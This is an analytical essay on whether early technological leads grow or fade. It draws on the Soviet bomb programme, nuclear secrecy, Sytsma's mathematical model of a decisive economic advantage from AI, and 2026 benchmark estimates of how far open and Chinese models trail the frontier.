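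Gordin argues that industry held the Soviets back far more than physics did, and that Stalin overcame this by forcing an impoverished economy to put the bomb first. No country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which Gordin says took three and a half years. Followers still had to do the construction work, even when they knew that a bomb was possible and had stolen plans for one.

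American officials also badly overestimated how long their lead would last. Groves told Congress in October 1945 that another powerful country would need 5 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb. In September 1948, less than a year before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves, for example, knew about the uranium monopoly and had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. He also knew more than anyone about the Soviet spies, but he seems not to have taken them into account.

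### The graphite secret

Before the Manhattan Project began, nuclear physicists tried to slow a rival by keeping their results secret, but their first attempt failed. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish on nuclear chain reactions, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Wellerstein says American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published anyway. Ord points out that three other physicists had thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another, so secrecy could hardly have hidden the idea for long.

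A second attempt at secrecy went better. Some reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which was cheap, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In April 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University used four tons of graphite to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Their result of 3.0 millibarns (a unit for the chance of absorption) was low enough to make graphite promising. Szilard and the Columbia physicist George Pegram wanted the figure kept secret, and Fermi did not publish it.

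Nine months later, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Germany measured 7.5 millibarns and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German programme then concentrated on heavy water and never got a reactor working. Richard Rhodes concludes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that American secrecy came just in time to keep the Germans away from a cheap moderator, since Fermi's figure would have exposed Bothe's mistake.

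Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, dispute the idea that Germany rejected graphite because of a mistaken measurement. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite did absorb too many neutrons, with an absorption cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, because it contained boron. The comparable figure for the graphite in the first American reactor is 4.1 millibarns. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The German army's review of February 1942 noted small impurities but described purer carbon as practically impossible to make.

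The Americans solved the problem by using unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and giving their graphite orders the highest wartime priority. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind. Fermi's figure of 3.0 millibarns is close to the modern value, but this was largely luck, according to Park and colleagues. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

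If they are right, publication would not have given Germany a graphite reactor. German physicists might still have learned from it that purer graphite was worth looking for, a year before Hanle's discovery and while the army was more patient. So secrecy may have helped a little, but less than people commonly believe. The two attempts also suggest that an expensive measurement is easier to hide than an idea that several people are about to have.

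### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Its stated scope, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011), was the project's administrative history and "the basic scientific knowledge" behind the work. The book describes the purchase of graphite to measure how many neutrons it absorbed, research that Szilard had fought to conceal five years earlier. But it does not explain implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing it with explosives. Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) describes the book's approach to openness as "a very delicate game."

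A Moscow publisher issued a Russian translation of the Smyth Report in 1946, and Wellerstein writes on the blog Restricted Data that it was apparently quite widely available. After the first American printing, someone removed a sentence about reactor "poisoning", in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. In a post that the blogger voiks reproduces in *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»*, Wellerstein shows that the Russian edition contains the deleted sentence word for word, even though it is presented as following the later American text. Deleting the sentence after the first printing therefore did not keep it from Soviet readers.

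How much the book helped the Soviet Union is disputed. It confirmed which of several expensive routes to a bomb had worked, and Soviet engineers could read it without permission to see the stolen documents. But the spies had already supplied more detail, including the implosion design, which the book left out. Bush told Truman that the real secret lay mainly in how to construct the bombs and in the manufacturing processes. The Soviet project had both the book and the spies, so their effects can't be cleanly separated, but the book probably mattered less. It may have guided the many people working on reactors and factories more than the few who designed the bomb.

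### Ding's case for diffusion

The atomic bomb had one main use, whereas steam power, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and prompt further inventions across the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that being first matters much less for general-purpose technologies.

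Ding argues that the largest gains from a new technology arrive decades later, once many industries have adopted it, and go to the state that spreads it most widely. In this theory, spreading a technology depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers and shared technical standards than on a few brilliant laboratories. Ding is arguing against the view that a state rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

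One of Ding's cases covers 1870 to 1914. German companies dominated the new synthetic dye industry, and German universities led the world in chemistry. But the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Ding argues that this happened because American firms in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers.

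This case is hard to interpret because the United States had other advantages, including a huge home market. The economic historian Gavin Wright showed in 1990 that American manufactured exports of the period drew heavily on the country's abundant minerals. A country with cheap iron, coal and copper might have overtaken Britain even with fewer engineers. Ding studies three industrial revolutions, which is too few to separate these causes. His theory also concerns economic power over decades, so it doesn't rule out that a state might gain a decisive military advantage from a short lead.

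### Why AI may be different

AI models are easier to copy than any of these technologies were. The imitators Mansfield studied still paid about two thirds of the original cost. Even with perfect drawings from a spy, the Soviet Union would still have had to build its own plants to separate uranium isotopes, a step that Ord estimates took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Stolen model weights are a finished product, so an AI lead could vanish much faster than the American nuclear monopoly did, especially if the leader has few other advantages over its rivals.

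The other difference, which favours the leader, is that an AI model can help to build its successor, while an atomic bomb does not help anyone design a better one. Samsung is the closest business parallel, since success in one generation paid for the next, but its rivals could raise money and hire engineers too. In an intelligence explosion, a follower might not have time to respond as Golder and Tellis's late entrants did.

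AI self-improvement could also undermine Ding's argument. Earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn new skills and redesign factories around them. AI that can do the engineering itself might shorten this process to a few years, and the country with the best AI might then also spread it fastest. But that country would still have to build power stations, change laws and persuade organisations to work differently, and countries with weaker models could be better at all of these.

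## When does an early economic lead grow instead of fading?

Most leads in earlier technologies faded, and the economist Jason Furman thinks leads in AI may fade too. In the interview *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he points out that customers can easily switch between ChatGPT and Claude and, unlike Facebook users, don't need to use the same one as their friends. The United States and China also copy each other's discoveries. Furman compares better models to ever faster cars. A few users, such as cybersecurity teams, need the most capable model, but most people can get by with a much less capable one.

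A lead could still grow if the income or experience it brings helps the leader pull ahead faster than its rivals can catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses its title to mean a lead that grows in this way until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this kind of advantage doesn't imply that the leader can dominate anyone by force. Sytsma built a mathematical model to find out when such an advantage would arise.

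### Two economies and the gaps between them

The model has two economies, or blocs, a leader and a follower. Each produces a single good using capital, human workers and AI agents. Output per person is

*Y* = *K*<sup>*α*</sup> [*X*(1 + *ηa*)]<sup>1−*α*</sup>

where *K* is capital per person, *X* is the quality of the bloc's technology, *a* is the number of AI agents per human worker and *η* is how productive each agent is compared with a human. The share of income that goes to capital, *α*, is 0.3. Sytsma assumes that AI can do every job a human can, so agents simply add to the workforce. An economy with two agents per human, each doing the work of four people, has nine times as much labour as it would have without AI.

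Sytsma then follows the gaps between the blocs:

- The technology gap, *x*, is how much better the leader's technology is.
- The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more labour the leader has as a result of using AI.
- The hardware gap, *h*, is how much more capacity it has to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy.
- The income gap, *y*, is how much more it produces per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so three doublings take a leader from 2 times the follower's level to 4, then 16, then 256 times.

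The income gap also depends on how quickly investors respond. If capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, *y* = *x* + *z*. If it moves slowly, the gap starts at only 70% of that, and the rest follows over several years. Suppose the leader's technology is 1.2 times as good as the follower's and AI has given it twice as much labour. The leader's income is 2.4 times the follower's if capital moves quickly, but starts at 1.85 times if it moves slowly.

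### How the gaps change

Three equations give the rate at which each gap changes per year:

d*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *λ*<sub>x</sub>*x* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*<sub>z</sub>*z* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = *ψ* + *μy* + *λ*<sub>h</sub>*h*

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
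| *λ*<sub>x</sub> | How fast the technology gap fades by itself (if negative) or feeds on itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λ*<sub>z</sub> | How fast the deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λ*<sub>h</sub> | How fast the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much the leader's wider use of AI improves its technology | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better technology increases the leader's use of AI | 0 to 1 |
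| *μ* | How much higher income increases the leader's hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap halves every five years as the follower copies and catches up. If it is +0.14, the gap doubles every five years, because better AI helps the leader make still better AI. Sytsma models an intelligence explosion as a positive *λ*<sub>x</sub>.

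The "min" and "max" terms account for hardware limits. A developer learns only from AI that it runs, so deployment improves technology only as far as the hardware allows. When the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, *τ* pulls deployment back. Hardware is "scarce" here when the leader's advantage in using AI is larger than its advantage in chips and data centres, and "ample" otherwise. Hardware can therefore count as ample even when both blocs are short of chips.

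### Divergence without an intelligence explosion

Suppose the head starts have ended and *λ*<sub>x</sub> is negative, so every gap would fade if left alone. A lead can still grow if the gaps reinforce one another strongly enough.

With ample hardware, the relevant loop is the deployment flywheel. Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. A technology gap of *x* adds *ρx* to the deployment gap each year, while fading removes |*λ*<sub>z</sub>|*z*. These balance when *z* = *ρx*/|*λ*<sub>z</sub>|. A deployment gap of that size adds *βρx*/|*λ*<sub>z</sub>| to the technology gap each year, while fading removes |*λ*<sub>x</sub>|*x*. The technology gap grows if the addition is larger than the loss, which means

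*βρ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub>

With scarce hardware, the leader can't use more AI until it has built more capacity, so the loop runs through investment. Higher income pays for more hardware, more hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves technology and raises income again. With fast capital, the income gap is *x* + *h*, since hardware now sets how much AI the leader can use. The hardware gap therefore gains *μx* each year from technology, and fades at a net rate of |*λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ*|, because some of the extra income goes back into hardware. It settles at *μx*/|*λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ*|. Multiplying by *β* and comparing the result with the fading of the technology gap gives

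*βμ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>(*λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ*)

Slow capital delays the growth of the income gap, but it cannot stop a flywheel that meets the ample-hardware condition.

Sytsma illustrates the model with several scenarios. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and the follower catches up quickly. The "deployment flywheel" also has gaps that fade quickly, but very strong links between technology and use. The "stable gap" has moderate values throughout. Both conditions can be checked from the published parameters:

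| Scenario | Ample hardware: *βρ* against *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub> | Scarce hardware: *βμ* against *λ*<sub>x</sub>(*λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ*) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: fades | 0.0005 against 0.06: fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: grows | 0.01 against 0.015: fades |
| Deployment flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: grows | 0.09 against 0.02: grows |

The gap stays stable only because hardware is scarce. With unlimited chips, the feedback loop would be more than strong enough to keep the lead growing. But better technology increases deployment much faster than income increases hardware, so deployment soon reaches the hardware limit, and the investment loop is too weak to widen the lead further.

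Even then, the lead fades very slowly. With the scenario's parameters and fast capital, the gaps eventually halve about every 32 years, so the leader would still be well ahead after two decades. If *β* and *μ* were each a fifth higher, the scenario would just cross into divergence (0.0144 against 0.0135), but the gaps would take nearly 190 years to double. Over 20 years the two cases differ little in practice, even though one counts as convergence and the other as a decisive economic advantage.

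### The simulations

Nobody knows the true parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each parameter independently and uniformly from the ranges above. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and capital was either fast or slow. Each of the eight combinations had 500 runs.

Sytsma singled out runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the blocs start out equal, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to get there. If a leader that rich spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's output.

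| Head start | Capital | Gap fades | Gap grows, but stays below 100 times | Gap reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how often the gap faded. This follows from the equations, because neither condition for divergence includes the head start. The head start affects only how large the gaps are when the feedback begins to dominate.

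Many of the runs that diverged did so very slowly. Among those that stayed below the hundredfold mark, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's. It would be odd to call that decisive, although the gap was still growing.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *λ*<sub>x</sub>, which means they involved an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the deployment flywheel alone drove 2. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap alone because a leader that rapidly expands its use of AI soon runs short of hardware and can then expand only as fast as it builds more hardware.

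In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma finds that the hundredfold gap takes a median of about 10 years to reach with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took as little as 3 years.

### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The share of simulations that produce a hundredfold income gap depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it doesn't show that advanced AI has about an even chance of producing such a gap. Sytsma also presents the results as patterns in the model, not as forecasts.

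The range for *λ*<sub>x</sub>, from −0.30 to 0.50, matters most. Every value is equally likely, so 62.5% of draws are positive, which means an intelligence explosion is assumed from the start. All of these draws diverge when hardware is ample. A positive *λ*<sub>x</sub> multiplied by a negative *λ*<sub>z</sub> is negative, and *βρ* is never below zero, so the condition always holds. The same reasoning applies when hardware is scarce, because *λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ* is never positive within the ranges in the table.

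When *λ*<sub>x</sub> is negative, the scarce-hardware condition holds for about 47% of draws. Adding these to the draws with an intelligence explosion makes 80% that diverge and 20% that converge, which is almost exactly what the simulations found. The same calculation shows what would have happened with a different upper limit:

| Upper limit for *λ*<sub>x</sub> | Draws with an intelligence explosion | Draws in which the gap fades |
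|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (Sytsma's choice) | 62.5% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 40% |
| 0 | 0% | 53% |

The basis for the upper limit is weak. Sytsma starts from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and uses four. Software has recently progressed by about 1.4 per year on the logarithmic scale, so quadrupling the pace adds 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress survives copying, which gives 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. Sytsma chose the half and the quarter largely for simplicity, and other reasonable choices would give a very different limit.

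There is also a problem with using the estimate for *λ*<sub>x</sub>. If the leader has automated research and the follower hasn't, the leader gains a roughly fixed amount each year, which is how *φ* works. Using the estimate for *λ*<sub>x</sub> assumes that the leader's extra speed also keeps rising in proportion to its lead. That may be true if returns to AI research are high enough. But in the earlier example of two developers three months apart, the leader's fourfold advantage stopped growing once both had automated their research, which corresponds to a *λ*<sub>x</sub> of zero in Sytsma's model.

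The ranges for *β* and *ρ* also favour divergence, though Sytsma acknowledges that these two parameters have no empirical precedent. If *β* is 0.5, the midpoint of its range, a leader that has doubled its labour by using AI improves its technology by 41% relative to the follower every year from experience alone. With both parameters at 0.5, *βρ* is 0.25, while typical negative values of *λ*<sub>x</sub> and *λ*<sub>z</sub> multiply to only about 0.034. The flywheel would therefore diverge in most draws if the supply of hardware did not limit it.

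Separating the runs by mechanism gives shares that don't depend on how likely an intelligence explosion is, though they still depend on the other ranges. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive *λ*<sub>x</sub>, and 1,942 of them, or nearly 80%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about 5%. Without an intelligence explosion, a gap that large is unusual in the model, even with generous assumptions about learning from deployment.

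### How strong the loops might be in practice

Furman's observations can be read as claims about the parameters. If customers switch easily, deployment gaps fade quickly and *λ*<sub>z</sub> is strongly negative. If most people don't need the best model, better technology does little to increase use, so *ρ* is small. With *β* at 0.5 and typical rates of fading, the flywheel stops working once *ρ* falls below about 0.07. Furman makes an exception for national security, where the second-best model may not be good enough, but that is a small part of the economy.

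Reinvestment in hardware is easier to compare with data. Sytsma's range for *μ* corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national income a year on AI infrastructure, the top of which is something like wartime mobilisation. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, so the figure suggests a *μ* of at most about 0.025.

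At that level, with *λ*<sub>x</sub> at −0.15 and *λ*<sub>h</sub> in the middle of its range, the hardware loop would run away only if *β* were above 1.26, which is outside Sytsma's range. At 10% of GDP, a *β* of about 0.2 would be enough. So the present boom is probably too small to produce a decisive economic advantage by this route alone, but a country that spent several times as much might gain one. However, according to Epoch AI, AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and building computing capacity even faster would require dramatic economic changes.

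*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States already has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, even though its research lead is only a few months. On Sytsma's scale that is a gap of 2.2, which is larger than the largest and longest hardware head start in the simulations would produce by itself. Unless American use of AI is also more than nine times China's, the model's ample-hardware case applies, in which the strength of the flywheel matters more than the rate of reinvestment.

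For simplicity, Sytsma's model assumes that hardware improves technology only through deployment. But AI developers also use chips for research, so more computing power gives the leader a further advantage. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI models were equally capable. Adding this effect to Sytsma's model would make divergence more likely.

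Copying would have the opposite effect, and the model may understate it. Even at the most negative value of *λ*<sub>x</sub>, −0.30, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve by itself, whereas theft could close much of it overnight. If a technology gap halved in six months, *β* and *ρ* would each have to be at least about 0.56 for a flywheel with equal links to run away, compared with about 0.18 when *λ*<sub>x</sub> is −0.15.

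### Whether the follower can stop the divergence

Sytsma also simulated what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the inputs it needs to build more capacity. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, public purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Sytsma tested both on the runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap.

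| Response | Strength | Avoided a hundredfold gap, with an intelligence explosion | Avoided it, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial weakens several links in the loop between income, hardware and technology. It works much better without an intelligence explosion, because when *λ*<sub>x</sub> is positive, the technology gap keeps growing even if those links are weak. In runs where strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it still delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without an intelligence explosion, but only 1.3 years with one.

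This contrast arises partly because the interventions are small. Strong denial lowers *λ*<sub>x</sub> by 0.06, while the positive values in the simulations average about 0.25, so it can't turn most intelligence explosions into ordinary competition. The results therefore do not show that an intelligence explosion would resist every measure a follower might take, such as stealing the leader's models. The figures for runs without an intelligence explosion are also uncertain because they rest on only about 80 cases.

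Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if it begins early but much less often if later. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial is about equally effective across a range of early starting points, while moving from weak to strong denial at the fivefold mark triples the success rate.

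A real follower might not be able to cut off supplies to a leader five times as rich per person. It could do so only if it or its allies controlled something that the leader couldn't replace. The best-known AI export controls instead restrict the follower, with the United States limiting what China can buy. In the model, such restrictions would make divergence more likely.

### Trade, allies and other missing factors

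The two blocs don't trade goods with each other, and there are no other countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, explains why this matters. Davidson starts from a different reason why a lead might grow. If AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Larger economies might then grow faster, following

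*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is an economy's initial output and *k* sets the speed. Output rises without limit as *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t* approaches 1, which happens sooner for the larger economy. If one economy starts 1.5 times as large as another, it is 6 times as large when it is 90% of the way to that point, and 51 times as large at 99%. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but the gap could be huge by then.

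Trade changes this result because countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone got the same technology at once, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. One country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar change in relative size would take the United States to about 70%.

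The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology would spread. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn more by working with them. An American AI might help German workers build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave the robots and much of the know-how in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. An alliance could have an advantage here. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could trade freely with one another and exclude their rivals.

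Sytsma's assumption that AI can replace all human labour overstates the early effect of deployment. If AI and people need each other, adding more AI brings smaller gains until AI does most of the work. For example, if AI made up half of a bloc's effective labour, 1% more AI agents would raise the total by only about 0.5%. The deployment flywheel would therefore be weaker early on, when a follower would have the best chance of catching up.

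The equations are also linear, so the parameters stay the same however large the gap becomes. Once a condition for divergence holds, any lead grows without limit, whether it starts at one day or two years. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, divergence would end in a very large but finite gap. The gap could also stop growing while it was still fairly small, depending on how quickly copying improved.

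Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI always does what its operators intend. A leader using powerful AI throughout its economy would have the most to lose from accidents, sabotage or loss of control.

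## How long do leads between AI developers last now?

In Sytsma's model, a lead is less likely to keep growing if followers can copy the leader quickly. Recent leads in AI have been short. The best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to eight months, depending on the test, and the top American companies overtake one another within weeks. But these figures cover only public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released.

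### Measuring a lag

Raschka counts a model's lag from the day a leader's public model first matched its score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

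Lags measured at launch understate how far behind a follower is on average, because its lag grows by a day every day until its next release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 100 days apart. A developer that released a model every 100 days and was always 64 days behind at launch would be 164 days behind just before each new release, and 114 days behind on average. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is also an average over time, covering every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

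The result also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its scores on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of them. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months instead of four.

In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.27 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 166 days later, scored 147.15. Anthropic did not pass o3 until it released Claude Opus 4.5, 222 days after o3. The shortfall of 0.12 points, far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, adds 56 days to Anthropic's lag.

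Forecasts of how long a follower will need to reach today's frontier can be longer than these backward-looking lags. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, but expected Moonshot to need nearly nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic in April, on the same index. That forecast may prove too long, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index in November, and Epoch AI rates Fable 5.1 slightly above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview.

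### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test makes the biggest difference, as results for two Chinese open-weight models show. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* measured both on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives a lot of weight to coding and to tasks for AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested their hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both across several fields, reporting on V4 Pro in CAISI (2026) and on GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

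| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro, months behind | GLM-5.2, months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | About 2 | 0.6 to 2 (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | More than 7 | Just under 7 |
| US government tests in several fields | 8 | 6 |

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train on tasks that closely resemble those in public benchmarks. CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results and included some that are not public. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its four-month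 figure may be too low.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

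The estimate for cybersecurity is longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the frontier. This is consistent with Mozilla's figure, since a model can be close to the frontier overall but further behind in one field. Results also vary within cybersecurity. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities (84.5% against 83.8%) but scored much lower at building attacks that exploit them (54.4% against 78.0%).

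The gap may also be wider on long tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests.

### Open models against closed models

On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag of open models peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. How much the lag has fallen depends on the starting date, however. Raschka gives a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

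*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains these swings as cycles. A closed developer finds a better way to build models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did. OpenAI began one cycle in September 2024 with o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and open models took 8.5 months to match it. Anthropic began another in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, a reliable coding agent, which an open model matched in 4.8 months.

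Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each cycle. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models took 6 months to match it. Measured against GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by only about 30%.

Epoch AI's broader index shows no narrowing of the gap. Epoch AI found an average lag of 3 months, or about 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025, and a lag of 4 months, or 8 points, in early 2026. The 90% confidence interval for the 8-point figure is 7 to 11 points, so the gap may have widened slightly or not changed at all. In cybersecurity, by contrast, AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

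The gap between open and closed models has narrowed since late 2024 in coding, agent work and probably cybersecurity, but not clearly in general capability. It has not kept shrinking at a constant rate. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted that the gap would reach zero around the date in its title, but Raschka measured the gap at 93 days on that date.

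### China against the United States

The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between Chinese and American ones. People often treat them as one because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But Alibaba keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed, and Amazon has published the weights of Ergo. Among open models alone, China leads the United States by about three months on Raschka's index.

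Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 49 and 37 days earlier.

Other tests had less dramatic results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British and American institutes on 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of attack. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average.

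Forecasts depend just as heavily on the index. By extending the trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on Epoch AI's.

China has probably narrowed the gap since 2024. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, was almost 10 months behind, while the leading Chinese models of 2026 have been 1 to 3.5 months behind. CAISI's estimates of the gap fell from 8 months for V4 Pro to 6 for GLM-5.2, but two models released two months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

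### Company against company

Leads among the top closed developers are harder to express in months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 on Epoch AI's index. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since September 2024, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year, so the lead was worth

(174 − 169) / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

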